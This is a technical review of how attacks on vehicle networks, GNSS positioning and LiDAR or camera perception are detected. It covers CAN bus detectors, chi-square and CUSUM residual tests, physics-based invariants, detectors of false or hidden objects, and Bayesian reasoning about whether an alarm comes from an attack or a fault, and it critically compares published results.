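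The AUC of 0.831 overstates how well the detector works on the coolant attack. Only 5.4% of the stretches in that test were under attack, so even a modest false alarm rate would make false alarms outnumber real ones. Ameen and colleagues also report average precision, which reflects how many of the alarms are real. It was 0.218 for the coolant attack, where guessing would give 0.054, and 0.995 for the wheel speeds. They don't report a false positive rate. They trained the detector on the first 70% of each attack recording and tested it on the rest, so these scores measure how well it recognizes an attack it was trained on, in the same car.

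### Why a near-perfect score may not carry over

Koltai, Ács and Gazdag (2026), in *CAN We Trust Your Results?*, re-tested five published detectors on seven public datasets, training them only on normal traffic. The table covers three of the detectors: AssocRules, which learns which vehicle states occur together; FlowNGram, which learns the usual order of identifiers; and MBA-OCSVM, which learns a boundary around normal traffic statistics. The figures are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of normal traffic correctly passed, so guessing gives 50%.

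| Dataset (vehicle) | AssocRules | FlowNGram | MBA-OCSVM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car-Hacking (Hyundai Sonata) | 98.8% | 82.8% | 98.3% |
| DAGA (Volvo V40) | 67.6% | 99.8% | 56.6% |
| OTIDS (Kia Soul) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 89.0% |
| CIDv2 (Opel Astra) | 50.0% | 80.0% | 82.8% |
| CIDv2 (Renault Clio) | 90.0% | 71.0% | 87.2% |
| ROAD | 57.8% | 55.6% | 96.5% |

Each detector did well on the data its inventors used. FlowNGram was almost perfect on DAGA but no better than chance on OTIDS. The attacks in the Opel and Renault rows are identical, yet AssocRules scored 50% on one car and 90% on the other, so the difference very likely comes from the cars' normal traffic.

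False positive rates vary just as much. CANet, a neural network that tries to reconstruct each signal and raises an alarm when it fails, usually had a false positive rate below 1% in its inventors' tests, according to the 2025 survey. Koltai and colleagues trained it on normal traffic from ROAD and tried a range of settings. The version with the best AUC caught 48% of the attacks and raised a false alarm on 26% of normal cases. On CrySyS, another dataset from a real car, a version of CANet had a false positive rate of 2.3% but caught only 17% of attacks.

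Part of the problem is the datasets. Car-Hacking, which seems to be the most widely used, contains attacks recorded on a parked car and normal traffic recorded while driving, so a detector could score well by learning to tell whether the car is moving. SynCAN, the dataset introduced with CANet, is synthetic and has only a few signals, which behave much alike.

A high F1 score can also hide a detector's failure. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, but it ignores normal traffic that the detector correctly passes, so it can be high when most of the test data is attack traffic. On DAGA, MBA-OCSVM has an F1 score of 97.8%, although its balanced accuracy is close to guessing. Koltai and colleagues also left out SAIDuCANT, a widely cited timing detector, because its published results appeared to swap the counts of attacks caught and normal messages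 passed, an inconsistency its inventors confirmed.

Koltai and colleagues recommend combining several lightweight detectors that cover different attacks. This seems right for flooding, which some of the detectors caught well. It may not be enough for silencing, where the best F1 score of the three detectors in the table was 13.5%.

### What authentication and newer networks change

The direct remedy is for receivers to verify the origin of each message. The sender uses a secret key to compute a short code from the data and a counter, then attaches the code to the message. A receiver with the same key repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. The counter also lets the receiver reject replayed messages.

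Authentication codes take up much of a CAN message, which holds only 64 bits of data. *Kicking CAN Down the Road* (Serag, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 150 papers on CAN security, notes that AUTOSAR, the car industry's software standard, suggests a 24-bit code. That leaves 40 bits, so a longer reading needs a second message on an already busy bus. Many control units are also too slow to check every message they receive.

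Deciding which units should share keys is the harder problem. If all the units share one key, any hijacked unit can use it to impersonate the others. If each pair has its own key, a sender may have to transmit the same reading once for each receiver. One compromise is a central monitor that shares a different key with each unit and checks every message for the receivers. The monitor can use CAN's error mechanism to destroy a false message before the receivers finish reading it.

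Newer networks carry much longer messages than CAN. They include CAN FD, CAN XL and 10BASE-T1S, which runs Ethernet over a shared pair of wires. CANsec, still in development for CAN XL, and MACsec for Ethernet add encryption and authentication. Serag and colleagues analysed both mathematically and found that they protect against an outsider without the key but not against a hijacked unit that holds it. Neither stops a unit from flooding the shared wires with messages. Ethernet also lacks the error mechanism that lets a CAN monitor destroy a false message. Serag and colleagues therefore think CAN is easier to secure than its reputation suggests, and that most of its problems would carry over to a replacement.

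As with V2X messages, authentication can't detect a false reading from a genuine sender. A hijacked brake unit can send false readings with the right identifier, schedule, voltage and key. Serag and colleagues conclude that a detector can catch them only by comparing them with what the rest of the vehicle is doing. For example, if the brake unit reports hard braking, the car should be slowing down.

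## How are false position and motion readings detected?

A vehicle can check a reported position or speed against its own recent movement. A car that was travelling at 20 metres a second a moment ago can't suddenly be 40 metres ahead of where it should be, whatever its GNSS receiver reports. Most detectors of false position and motion therefore predict each reading, compare the prediction with the measurement, and raise an alarm if the gap is too large. They differ mainly in how they make the prediction and how they set the alarm threshold.

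### Testing one reading at a time

In the earlier example, a Kalman filter placed the car at 120 metres while its GNSS receiver gave 123. Whether this residual of 3 metres is suspicious depends on how much error is normal. The prediction had a variance of 1 and the reading a variance of 3. If their errors are independent, the variances add up to 4, so the residual has a standard deviation of 2 metres. Noise alone produces a gap of 3 metres or more about 13% of the time. The reading of 160 metres has a residual of 40, or 20 standard deviations, which noise would practically never produce.

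The usual test squares the residual r and divides it by its expected variance σ²:

z = r² / σ²

The value of z is 2.25 for the first residual and 400 for the second. If nobody is interfering and the noise is normally distributed, z follows a chi-square distribution, which a designer can use to set an alarm threshold. For example, a threshold of 6.63 gives a false positive rate of 1%.

A vehicle usually checks several measurements together, so r becomes a list of residuals and the variance becomes a matrix, Σ. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, give the general form:

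z = rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r

Σ combines the uncertainty of the prediction with the noise of the sensors, and its inverse scales each residual by its normal error. Suppose a car's position residual has a standard deviation of 2 metres along the road and 0.5 metres across it, and the two errors are independent. An error of 2 metres gives z = 1 if it is along the road and z = 16 if it is across it. With no attack, the average of z equals the number of measurements, so the threshold has to rise with that number. For two measurements, the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate is 9.21.

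At ten checks a second, a false positive rate of 1% means a false alarm every ten seconds on average. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) expresses this rate as the average run length, the average number of readings between false alarms, which is one divided by the false alarm rate. One false alarm an hour corresponds to an average run length of 36,000 readings. In the example with one measurement, achieving this raises the threshold from 6.63 to about 17.6, so the residual has to exceed 8.4 metres, more than the width of two lanes, before the alarm goes off.

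### Adding up small errors

The test above can miss a false position that drifts slowly, because the filter's estimate follows the drift and each new prediction starts from the wrong place. The residual can stay near 1 metre while the total error grows to tens of metres.

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, catches this by keeping a running total S:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + |r(t)| − b)

At each step, the test adds the size of the new residual to a running total and subtracts a fixed allowance, b, for ordinary noise. The total can't fall below zero, so a long run of small residuals doesn't hide a later error.

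Suppose b is 0.5 metres, the alarm goes off when S exceeds 3 metres, and the residual stays at 1 metre. S grows by 0.5 metres at each step, so it reaches 3 metres at step 6 and sets off the alarm at step 7, when it reaches 3.5 metres. A test that checked each residual separately against a threshold of 2 metres would never raise an alarm.

The allowance, b, has to be larger than the average residual in normal driving. If that average is 0.4 metres, setting b to 0.5 makes the total tend to fall. If tree cover raises the average to 0.6, the total climbs by about 0.1 a step and crosses the threshold after about 30 steps, even though there is no attack.

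A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. The table compares the steady 1-metre residual with a harmless disturbance, in which reflections from a tall building cause three consecutive residuals of 2 metres. In both cases b is 0.5 metres.

| Alarm threshold for S | Steady 1-metre residual (attack) | Three 2-metre residuals (no attack) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 m | Alarm at step 5 | False alarm at step 2 |
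| 3 m | Alarm at step 7 | False alarm at step 3 |
| 6 m | Alarm at step 13 | No alarm |

If the vehicle takes one reading a second, ignoring the building costs it six more seconds on the wrong course.

A test that compares the probability of the readings under attack with their probability in normal driving could in theory do better, but it requires knowing what readings under attack look like, and an attacker can choose any pattern. Murguia and Ruths therefore run the CUSUM on the score z, which needs only a model of normal behaviour. In their tests on a simulated chemical reactor, it was better than the chi-square test at limiting the harm that an undetected attack could do. It is harder to tune, though, because designers have to approximate the threshold for a chosen false alarm rate, while an exact formula gives the chi-square threshold.

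### Predicting from the physics of the vehicle

Both tests can only be as accurate as the prediction they use. One way to make that prediction is to use the laws of motion. In a survey of attack detection for autonomous vehicles, Akowuah and Kong define a physical invariant as a property that is always true of a physical system because its state evolves according to physical laws.

For a car, the usual motion model is the bicycle model, which treats each pair of wheels, front and rear, as a single wheel. It predicts changes in the car's heading and position from its speed and steering angle. Suppose a car with 2.8 metres between its axles, and its centre of mass midway between them, is moving at 10 metres a second with its front wheels turned by 5 degrees. The model predicts that after one second the heading will have changed by about 18 degrees and the car will be about 2 metres to the side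 of its original line. If the GNSS track continues straight, the residual after that second is about 2 metres.

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, built an early detector of this kind for drones and small ground rovers. They started with a template of linear equations for each type of vehicle, then found the coefficients that best fitted recordings of the vehicle on training missions. The resulting equations, which they call control invariants, predict how the vehicle will respond to its next command.

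A short piece of code in the vehicle's control loop compares the prediction with the sensor readings, adds up the errors over a fixed window of time, and raises an alarm if the sum exceeds a threshold. On 11 vehicles, it detected false sensor readings, false motor commands and corrupted control settings. It added less than 2.3% to the computing load and raised no false alarms in normal operation.

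*SAVIOR* (Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues, 2020) replaced the linear equations in this design with nonlinear ones. It used 12 equations for a four-rotor drone and the bicycle model for a car built on a toy-sized rally chassis. It also replaced the fixed window with a CUSUM, because a window that resets to zero discards evidence of a weak attack before enough has accumulated.

The drone raised an alarm 0.2 seconds after a false GNSS position appeared. The small car raised one 0.1 seconds after its camera image was replaced with one that shifted its lane position by half a metre. Software on the vehicle supplied the false values in both tests, so the tests measured how fast the detector reacts to a wrong value, but not how well it handles a real radio or light source.

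In their comparison on the drone, SAVIOR caught nearly all attacks with a false positive rate below 2%, compared with about 40% for the older method. The 40% applies to a threshold low enough to catch almost all attacks, so it doesn't contradict the zero false positive rate that Choi and colleagues reported.

Quinonez and colleagues point out that a vehicle would not need sensors if a model could predict its behaviour exactly. Because no model of this kind is perfect, some false readings will always fit within its uncertainty, so they also measured how much damage an undetected attack could do. When false altitude readings stayed below each detector's threshold, the drone crashed under the older method, but under SAVIOR it drifted slightly and returned to its altitude when the attack ended. A tighter model may therefore limit the damage even from attacks it fails to detect.

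The other weakness is that the model can leave out forces acting on the vehicle. In simulation, a sudden rise in wind speed made SAVIOR raise a false alarm, because the drone was correcting for a force that SAVIOR's model didn't include. Adding a simulated wind sensor fixed this. Road vehicles are less exposed to wind, but an icy road or a heavy load probably causes similar errors in a model tuned on dry tarmac with an empty car.

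Later systems use these detectors as a trigger. The system in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues, 2024) relies on an existing detector for the first alert, then identifies which sensor is under attack.

### Checks inside the GNSS receiver

A receiver can also check the radio signal itself for signs of spoofing before it calculates a position. Military GPS signals are encrypted, but civilian ones are neither encrypted nor authenticated, so an ordinary receiver can't verify who sent them.

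*GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* describes several other ways to detect spoofing. Two receivers can compare the encrypted part of the signal without decoding it, since both should pick up the same pattern. A receiver can check for unusual signal strength or arrival times, though normal variation makes it hard to set a baseline for a moving car. With several antennas, it can also estimate the direction of each signal. If all the signals come from one place, that suggests a single spoofing device, since genuine signals come from satellites spread across the sky.

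Most of these methods need extra hardware, heavy computation or access to data that ordinary receivers don't provide. Other researchers have compared GPS positions with mobile phone and Wi-Fi signals or with trusted roadside equipment, but this works only where there is coverage. A vehicle may use several countermeasures at once, and a Bayesian model can combine them into one risk figure.

### Comparing GNSS with the vehicle's motion

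Checks against the vehicle's own motion need no change to the receiver, which is probably why so many detectors for autonomous vehicles use them. *GPS-IDS* (Abrar, Yousseef and colleagues, 2024) combines a bicycle model with machine learning. The model supplies 14 quantities. Six describe the GPS fix, including the number of satellites and the expected precision, six describe the vehicle's position and motion, and the other two are the steering angle and the distance from the planned path. A classifier then labels each record as normal or under attack.

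To train and test it, they built a public dataset, AV-GPS, using a GPS-guided rover one-tenth the size of a truck. The rover weighed 2.5 kilograms and moved at about 1 metre a second. It drove 180 normal rounds and 65 under attack at two sites in Tucson. They added data from a driving simulator with 100 vehicles in a small town.

A neural network had the highest average F1 score of the seven classifiers on both the rover data (94.4%) and the simulated data (97.1%). In one continuous recording of the rover, it raised an alarm 10 seconds after the attack began, while the rover's own Kalman filter check took 23 seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers about 140 metres in 10 seconds, though Abrar and colleagues note that the attack needed 4 to 7 seconds to take effect.

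The comparison with the Kalman filter is weak evidence for the network, because the rover's check is a failsafe that acts only when the uncertainty of two sensors stays too high for a second. Abrar and colleagues didn't compare the network with a tuned chi-square or CUSUM test. In the attack they plot in detail, the rover's reported speed jumped to 80 metres a second and its reported distance from the path to more than 740 metres. Either test should catch errors of that size almost at once.

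The inputs also include latitude and longitude. If the false positions lie in a part of the map where the rover never drove, a classifier can score well by learning to recognize that area. Abrar and colleagues report a false positive rate of 0.21%, but they measured it on the same recording they used to choose the alarm threshold.

The group has carried the work on, and parts of GPS-IDS reappear in a chapter from 2026, *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*.

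The 2025 DBSCAN detector uses recordings that Honda's research institute made with a full-sized car on city, suburban and motorway roads around San Francisco. A small neural network uses the last ten readings of speed and heading to predict how far the car has moved. The detector compares this prediction with the distance GPS gives.

It uses two thresholds. The fixed one is the largest error in a set of clean recordings, which is 1.79 metres for displacement and 2.91 metres per second for speed. When an error exceeds it, simple rules identify the type of attack. For example, if GPS reports no movement while the speedometer shows some, the attack is making a moving car look stationary.

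The adaptive threshold is meant to catch small, repeated errors. It uses a modified version of DBSCAN, a method that normally groups points that lie close together and treats isolated ones as noise. This version keeps only one cluster, for normal errors, and drops the minimum number of points a cluster needs. The result is close to a running average with an alarm at five standard deviations. The detector updates the average and standard deviation after each reading it doesn't flag. Since the average starts from 120,000 clean readings, a few false ones that slip through barely change it.

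Each type of attack was simulated in 25 cases by editing the recorded GPS positions. In the hardest type, the position moved in 101 steps of 1.41 metres, each below the fixed threshold, until it was off by about 141 metres. The paper reports that the detector caught every false reading in these cases and passed 99.18% of normal ones, with an overall accuracy of 98.38%.

Those three numbers can't all be right. Accuracy is a weighted average of the share of attacks caught and the share of normal readings passed, so it must lie between 99.18% and 100% here. The error may be a minor mistake, but it affects the result that matters most for slow drift.

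For attacks that lead a moving car off its route, the detector correctly classified 98.62% of normal readings as normal. The car produces a new displacement ten times a second, so this rate would mean about eight false alarms a minute in normal driving.

### Accumulating weak disagreement

*High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection* (Sabir, Pang and Ashraf, 2026) adds a neural network to the idea behind the CUSUM. Between each pair of readings, the detector compares the movement that GNSS implies with the movement that onboard sensors imply, then scales the difference by its expected uncertainty to get a chi-square score like the one above.

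The detector then subtracts the score's normal level and a margin from the score, and adds the result to a running total that can't go below zero. Unlike in a standard CUSUM, the total can also shrink a little at each step, so older evidence counts for less. The network receives the current residual, how fast it is changing, the running total, and a marker for missing data. It outputs a probability of spoofing, and the alarm goes off only when that probability has stayed high for eight readings in a row.

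Sabir and colleagues removed parts of the input one at a time to see what each contributes. Without the running total, the detector caught 12% of attack readings instead of 85%, and its average delay rose from 3.5 to 166 seconds. Without the rate of change, it still caught the attacks, but its false positive rate rose from 0.27% to 33%. The network also helps, but it can't make up for a missing running total.

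The detector was trained on the largest set of rover recordings in AV-GPS, without absolute coordinates because it might have used them as a shortcut, and was then applied unchanged to the other two sets.

| Recordings | False positive rate | Attacks detected | Average delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out part of the training set | 0.27% | All | 3.5 s |
| A different site, with more trees | 1.3% | 75% | 19 s |
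| One continuous run, including the start of attacks | 12.7% | Both | 35 s |

The test in the last row is the closest to real use, and the plain Kalman filter check did better on it. The check detected both attacks after an average of 25.5 seconds, with no false alarms. The new detector was six seconds faster on one attack and 25 seconds slower on the other. A single run with two attacks is weak evidence, but it gives no reason to replace the simpler check yet.

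Sabir and colleagues also re-ran the GPS-IDS classifiers, training and tuning them on the first set only. The neural network that had performed best in Abrar and colleagues' tests raised false alarms on an average of 55% of normal readings across the three sets, and on 82% in the worst set. Abrar and colleagues had reported an F1 score of 99% for the same kind of network, trained on the first set and tested on the second.

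The re-run differed from the original study in several ways. Sabir and colleagues rebuilt the inputs from the published description, got 15 variables instead of 14, and chose their alarm settings differently. They also kept each stretch of driving entirely in either the training or the test data, but that can't explain the gap on the second set, which was separate from the training data in both studies. Until someone explains the gap, the original scores are weak evidence that GPS-IDS would work at a new site.

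The word "subtle" in the 2026 title also calls for some caution, because the detector's test data comes from the same rover attacks, and the one that Abrar and colleagues plot was obvious. The DBSCAN tests included gradual drift, but only in edited recordings. None of these GNSS detectors has yet been tested against a slow, real spoofing signal on a full-sized car.

They also assume that the onboard motion readings are true, as Sabir and colleagues state explicitly. A car's wheel speeds arrive over the CAN bus, so checking GNSS against them depends on the checks that protect the bus.

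## How are false or missing objects detected?

A vehicle can predict its own position a second ahead but not which objects it will encounter, so detectors of false objects check for properties that real objects share. A real car blocks light, moves smoothly, and appears in the same place to different sensors. A false car usually lacks at least one of these properties, and a hidden car tends to leave traces in the sensor data.

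### Light that passes through an object

LiDAR pulses can't pass through a car's body. If many of the pulses aimed at a reported car return from the road behind it, the car probably isn't there. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on LiDAR, gives this as the principle behind CARLO, a detector from 2020. One version of CARLO takes all the points in the object's direction and calculates what share of them lie beyond it:

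share behind = points behind / (points in front + points inside + points behind)

If the LiDAR receives 300 returns from the direction of a detected car, a real car might account for 290 of them and let 10 through its windows, so about 3% come from behind it. A false car made of 60 points would leave 240 returns, or 80%, from the real surfaces behind it. CARLO deletes any object for which this share exceeds a threshold.

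A related detector, Shadow-Catcher, examines the region behind an object, where a real object would block pulses and leave a shadow. Shadows can also reveal hidden objects, which still block light. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (2024) describes a method that searches the area just ahead of the vehicle for empty regions, then checks whether a detected object accounts for each one. An unexplained shadow may belong to an obstacle that the software has missed.

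Sensor noise and gaps in the LiDAR's coverage also leave empty regions, so this method can raise false alarms. In heavy traffic, shadows overlap and become hard to match to individual objects. The method cannot check an object that casts no shadow.

### Too few points for the distance

In real recordings, the density of laser points on a car falls roughly in inverse proportion to distance, so a car 10 metres away has about four times the point density of one at 40 metres. *Exorcising "Wraith"* (Xiao, Pan and colleagues, 2023) found that false cars don't follow this pattern and often have sparse points even when they appear close.

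A fixed rule would delete too many real cars, since a car half hidden behind another is also close and returns few points. Xiao and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network that divides the space around the vehicle into columns one metre square and classifies whether the points in each column look like part of a real object at that distance. If too few of a detected car's columns pass, the software deletes the detection.

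On KITTI, a public set of driving recordings, the method removed at least 70% of false cars in most tests, while the best earlier method removed less than 30%. In a simulator running Baidu Apollo, the attack succeeded 54% of the time without the method and never with it. The optimized version added 9 milliseconds to each detection. CARLO took half a second per scan in the version described above and 2.5 seconds in a more detailed one.

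The method sometimes deletes real cars, especially distant ones. Xiao and colleagues argue that this does little harm, because typical tracking software drops an object only after 60 missed frames in a row, or two seconds at 30 frames a second. This argument is stronger for cars the vehicle is already tracking than for those that first come into view at close range.

Tests by Sato and colleagues have made two other assumptions in the earlier work outdated. The first was that an attacker could inject at most 200 points per scan. The second was that hiding an object required placing a specially made one on the road in advance, which was part of the reason the earlier work left hidden objects aside. Many researchers worry more about hidden objects than false ones because hiding an object is more likely to cause a fatal collision, as *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) notes, yet most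 published checks look for false objects.

### Objects with no history

A real object's position should be consistent with where it was a moment ago. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) introduced a detector called 3D-TC2, which predicts where each object should be and compares the prediction with the boxes that the perception software draws. One weakness of this method is that the boxes often fit small or distant objects badly.

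Cho, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *ADoPT*, apply the same idea to the raw points:

1. The detector takes the last ten scans and estimates how each point is moving.
2. It shifts the old points to where they should be now and overlays them on the new scan.
3. It groups nearby points into clusters and discards isolated points as noise.
4. It removes every cluster that contains at least one old point. Any cluster that remains has appeared from nowhere and may be false.

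The table shows how often three detectors raised an alarm on nuScenes, another public set of driving recordings, with dense false objects of up to 200 points added to some scans.

| Detector | Clean scans (false positive rate) | False car | False cyclist | False pedestrian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CARLO | 47.2% | 48.0% | 49.4% | 48.0% |
| 3D-TC2 | 20.7% | 98.6% | 95.0% | 56.9% |
| ADoPT | 4.5% | 97.2% | 98.3% | 95.2% |

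CARLO did no better than chance. Even on the sparser false cars it was designed to detect, it caught only 54%, with a false positive rate of 48%. ADoPT caught 85% of these cars, with a false positive rate of 9.3%.

ADoPT's figures are probably optimistic, because Cho and colleagues tuned its settings separately for dense and sparse attacks, and on the road the type of attack isn't known in advance. At ten scans a second, even a 4.5% false positive rate means 27 false alarms a minute.

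ADoPT is also too slow. It takes 2.1 seconds, during which a car at 60 km/h travels 35 metres. A faster version takes 0.7 seconds but keeps only about 87% of the accuracy.

The larger gap is that Cho and colleagues tested only false objects that appear in a single scan, while one that persists long enough to make a vehicle brake has a history across scans. They suggest deleting false points as soon as the detector finds them, so that no history builds up, but they didn't test this.

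Ordinary traffic can also look suspicious. A cyclist who rides out from behind a van has no recent history, and the ten-scan memory helps only if the LiDAR detected the cyclist before the van blocked its view. Zhang and colleagues note that, in general, such checks can exploit an attacker's imprecision only if the resulting errors differ measurably from normal variation.

### Objects that don't fit their label

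Some attacks leave an object in place but change the label the software gives it, for example from car to pedestrian. Checks based on light and history can't detect these attacks because the object is real, but checks based on its behaviour can.

*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) presents PercepGuard, which checks whether an object's track fits its label. An object labelled as a pedestrian that keeps pace with traffic is probably a vehicle. PercepGuard also uses context, such as the autonomous vehicle's own speed. The paper reports a 99% true positive rate and a 5% false positive rate, even against attackers who know about the check.

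Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) got a much worse result in *PhySense*, where they re-tested PercepGuard to compare it with their own detector. PercepGuard still caught 95.9% of the attacks, but its false positive rate was 23%. One reason was that physical attacks often fail in some frames, which leaves gaps in the object's track. The object then seems to jump, and PercepGuard mistook some cyclists for vehicles because they appeared to move too fast.

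PhySense estimates each object's three-dimensional size, surface texture, behaviour, and relations with other objects, such as whether it is following the car in front. A conditional random field, a probabilistic model that links related objects in a graph, then finds the set of labels that best fits all this evidence. If the resulting label for an object differs from the camera software's, PhySense raises an alarm and suggests the correction.

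Yu and colleagues tested PhySense on nuScenes, KITTI and simulated driving. It caught over 99% of the false labels in each, in an average of 37 milliseconds on a powerful desktop computer. The false positive rate was zero on KITTI and about 5% on the other two. At the 5% rate, a vehicle that passes 100 objects on a city street would get about five false alarms. Most of the errors confuse cars with trucks, though, which a vehicle treats in much the same way. Object size mattered most to the system's accuracy, and without it PhySense suggested the right label in only 70% of cases, compared with 98% for the full system.

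These rates don't show how PhySense would respond to the camera software's ordinary mistakes, because Yu and colleagues included only objects that the software had labelled correctly before the attack. PhySense covers only five types of road user, and it has no label to check when the software misses a pedestrian entirely.

### Sensors that disagree

If a LiDAR reports a van ahead and the camera shows an empty road, one of them is wrong. *PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) detects such conflicts using the camera as its reference. It finds distinctive points in the image, such as corners and edges, calculates their 3D positions from successive frames, and predicts where they should appear in the next frame.

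Suppose the vehicle's software reports an obstacle 10 metres ahead, but the image points in that spot belong to a kerb 40 metres away. If PhyScout uses the 10-metre distance to predict where those points will appear in the next frame, the large prediction error exposes the false obstacle. PhyScout detects a hidden object when the software stops reporting the car ahead but the car's corners and edges still appear where PhyScout predicts.

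PhyScout detected false, hidden and mislabelled objects in 55 to 58 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, in tests with the Apollo driving software in the open-source simulator CARLA. Apollo took 208 milliseconds to turn a false reading into a driving command, so PhyScout's alarm could arrive in time to block the command. However, Xu and colleagues inserted the false data directly into Apollo's software and showed one example of each attack, not detection rates over many drives.

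The only physical test of PhyScout used a small ground robot indoors, moving at 1 metre a second towards a stop sign. PhyScout caught every attempt to hide the sign and raised no false alarms. However, a few runs on a taped-out track are weak evidence of how well it would work on a car in traffic, and darkness or fog would leave it with fewer image points to follow.

Relying on the camera is also risky. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that attacks on the camera harmed the combined system far more than the radar attacks it tested, and concluded that designers shouldn't treat camera data as reliable by default. PhyScout may be less exposed because it follows corners and edges without depending on a network to recognize objects, but it still needs a reliable image.

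According to the same 2026 study, a disagreement between sensors may not show which one is wrong. Fog can hide a pedestrian from the camera but not from the radar, which looks much like an attack that adds a false pedestrian to the radar data. The study suggests that checks over time may supply the missing evidence. Other researchers use factor graphs to identify the faulty sensor.

Cross-sensor checks look for disagreement between sensors, so they miss errors that the sensors share. For example, an attack can mislead the camera and LiDAR together, or rain can hide the same distant car from both. Khan and colleagues list defences that compare sensors as a research gap.

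### Stopping false signals at the sensor

Manufacturers can also make a LiDAR harder to deceive. A false pulse has to arrive at the right moment to produce a point in the right place, and an attacker can't predict that moment if the LiDAR randomly varies its firing times. An error of 100 billionths of a second moves a point by 15 metres, so a false wall breaks up into scattered points. With pulse fingerprinting, the LiDAR adds a recognizable mark to each pulse and rejects returns without it.

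These measures protect better against false objects than missing ones, because an attacker must place points accurately to create a convincing false car but only has to disrupt a real car's points to hide it. In tests by Sato and colleagues, for example, a pulse check did not stop an attack from hiding a pedestrian.

Neither measure stops a reflection, because the returning pulses are the LiDAR's own and have the right timing and fingerprint. Yahia and colleagues showed that a mirror beside the road can make a copy of a real object appear in an empty spot, and a real vehicle braked for the copy.

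*MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) detects such copies with a stricter version of the light test. Every false point appears behind the mirror, and a mirror is opaque, so no pulse could have come straight back from there. The copy is also dim, because the light strikes the mirror twice. If the mirror reflects half the light each time, only a quarter remains. The method looks for large flat surfaces with dim points apparently behind them, confirms the finding over at least four scans, and deletes the false points.

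On nine recordings of the real attack, MirrorGuard removed 96.3% of the false points, and 98.3% of the points it removed were false. CARLO and ADoPT missed the false object in all 191 cases. MirrorGuard took an average of 59 milliseconds per scan without a graphics card. In a simulator with Autoware driving, the vehicle stopped for the false object in all 20 attack runs without MirrorGuard and in none of the 20 with it. In all five unprotected runs with a car following, that car crashed into the vehicle.

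The recordings all show the same attack, with the vehicle moving at about 8 km/h. In simulation, MirrorGuard detected the copy in every drive at up to 30 km/h but missed it in two drives at 35 km/h, where it appeared in only three scans. The tracking software barely registered the copy in those two drives. Bouferroum and colleagues leave hidden objects and the effects of weather outside MirrorGuard's scope.

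## How does a probabilistic model get from an anomaly to its likely cause?

Most of the detectors described so far only raise an alarm. A few name a type of attack, but they rarely consider whether a fault or bad weather could be the cause instead. A probabilistic model starts with a list of possible causes and calculates how probable each one is, given what the vehicle has observed.

The calculation needs two numbers for each cause. The prior is the probability of the cause before the evidence is taken into account, and the likelihood is the probability of the evidence if that cause holds. Bayes' rule multiplies the two, then scales the results so that they add up to 1. The scaled result is the posterior, the probability of the cause after the evidence. For a cause C and evidence E:

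P(C | E) = P(E | C) × P(C) / P(E)

The vertical bar means "given". P(E) is the sum of P(E | C) × P(C) over every cause on the list.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. An anomaly detector on a car raises an alert. The model includes three possible causes: normal driving (a false alarm), a fault and an attack.

| Cause | Prior | Likelihood of the alert | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
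| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 0.989 | 0.01 | 0.00989 | 59% |
| Fault | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.00600 | 36% |
| Attack | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.00090 | 5% |

The products add up to 0.01679, and dividing each by that sum gives the posteriors. An attack is more likely than the other causes to set off the alert when it occurs, but it is the least probable explanation because attacks are so rare in the example.

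The car then detects that its GNSS position does not match the distance its wheels have covered. The model uses the posteriors from the first step as the priors for the second.

| Cause | After the alert | Likelihood of the disagreement | After both signs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 59% | 0.02 | 13% |
| Fault | 36% | 0.1 | 40% |
| Attack | 5% | 0.8 | 47% |

The disagreement is stronger evidence of an attack than the alert is, because an attack is eight times as likely as a fault to cause the disagreement but only 1.5 times as likely to cause the alert. Faults start out ten times as common as attacks, so the final odds of an attack versus a fault are 0.1 × 1.5 × 8 = 1.2.

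That narrow lead depends heavily on the prior. If attacks are ten times rarer, with a prior of 0.0001, the same two signs imply a probability of about 8% for an attack and 69% for a fault.

### When two signs are really one

Multiplying the likelihoods is valid only if the two signs are conditionally independent, meaning that once the cause is known, seeing one sign doesn't change the probability of the other. The signs may still often occur together, since an attack makes both more likely.

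If the detector had raised its alert by comparing GNSS with wheel data, a disagreement between the two would be certain given the alert, whichever of the three causes was responsible. The disagreement would therefore add no evidence, and the probability of an attack would stay near 5%.

Software that counted the same alert twice, as two independent pieces of evidence, would raise the probability of an attack from 5% to 18% and that of a fault to 80%, without any sign of the error.

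The problem also arises over time, because many detectors raise alerts in runs. A CUSUM total that crosses its threshold tends to stay above it for a while, so ten consecutive alerts are much weaker evidence than ten independent ones. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (Andersson and Dán, 2026) accounts for this by making the probability of each alert depend on whether the detector was already raising one a moment earlier.

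### Bayesian networks

Listing the probability of every combination of values becomes impractical as variables are added, since ten yes/no variables already have 1,024 combinations. The computer scientist Judea Pearl devised Bayesian networks in 1985, according to *Survey of Bayesian Network Applications to Intelligent Autonomous Vehicles (IAVs)* (Díaz de León Torres, Molina and Campoy, 2019). *A Constraint Propagation Approach to Probabilistic Reasoning* (Pearl, 2013), an early paper that went online much later, describes them as graphs without cycles. Each node is a variable, and each arrow is a direct influence of one variable on another.

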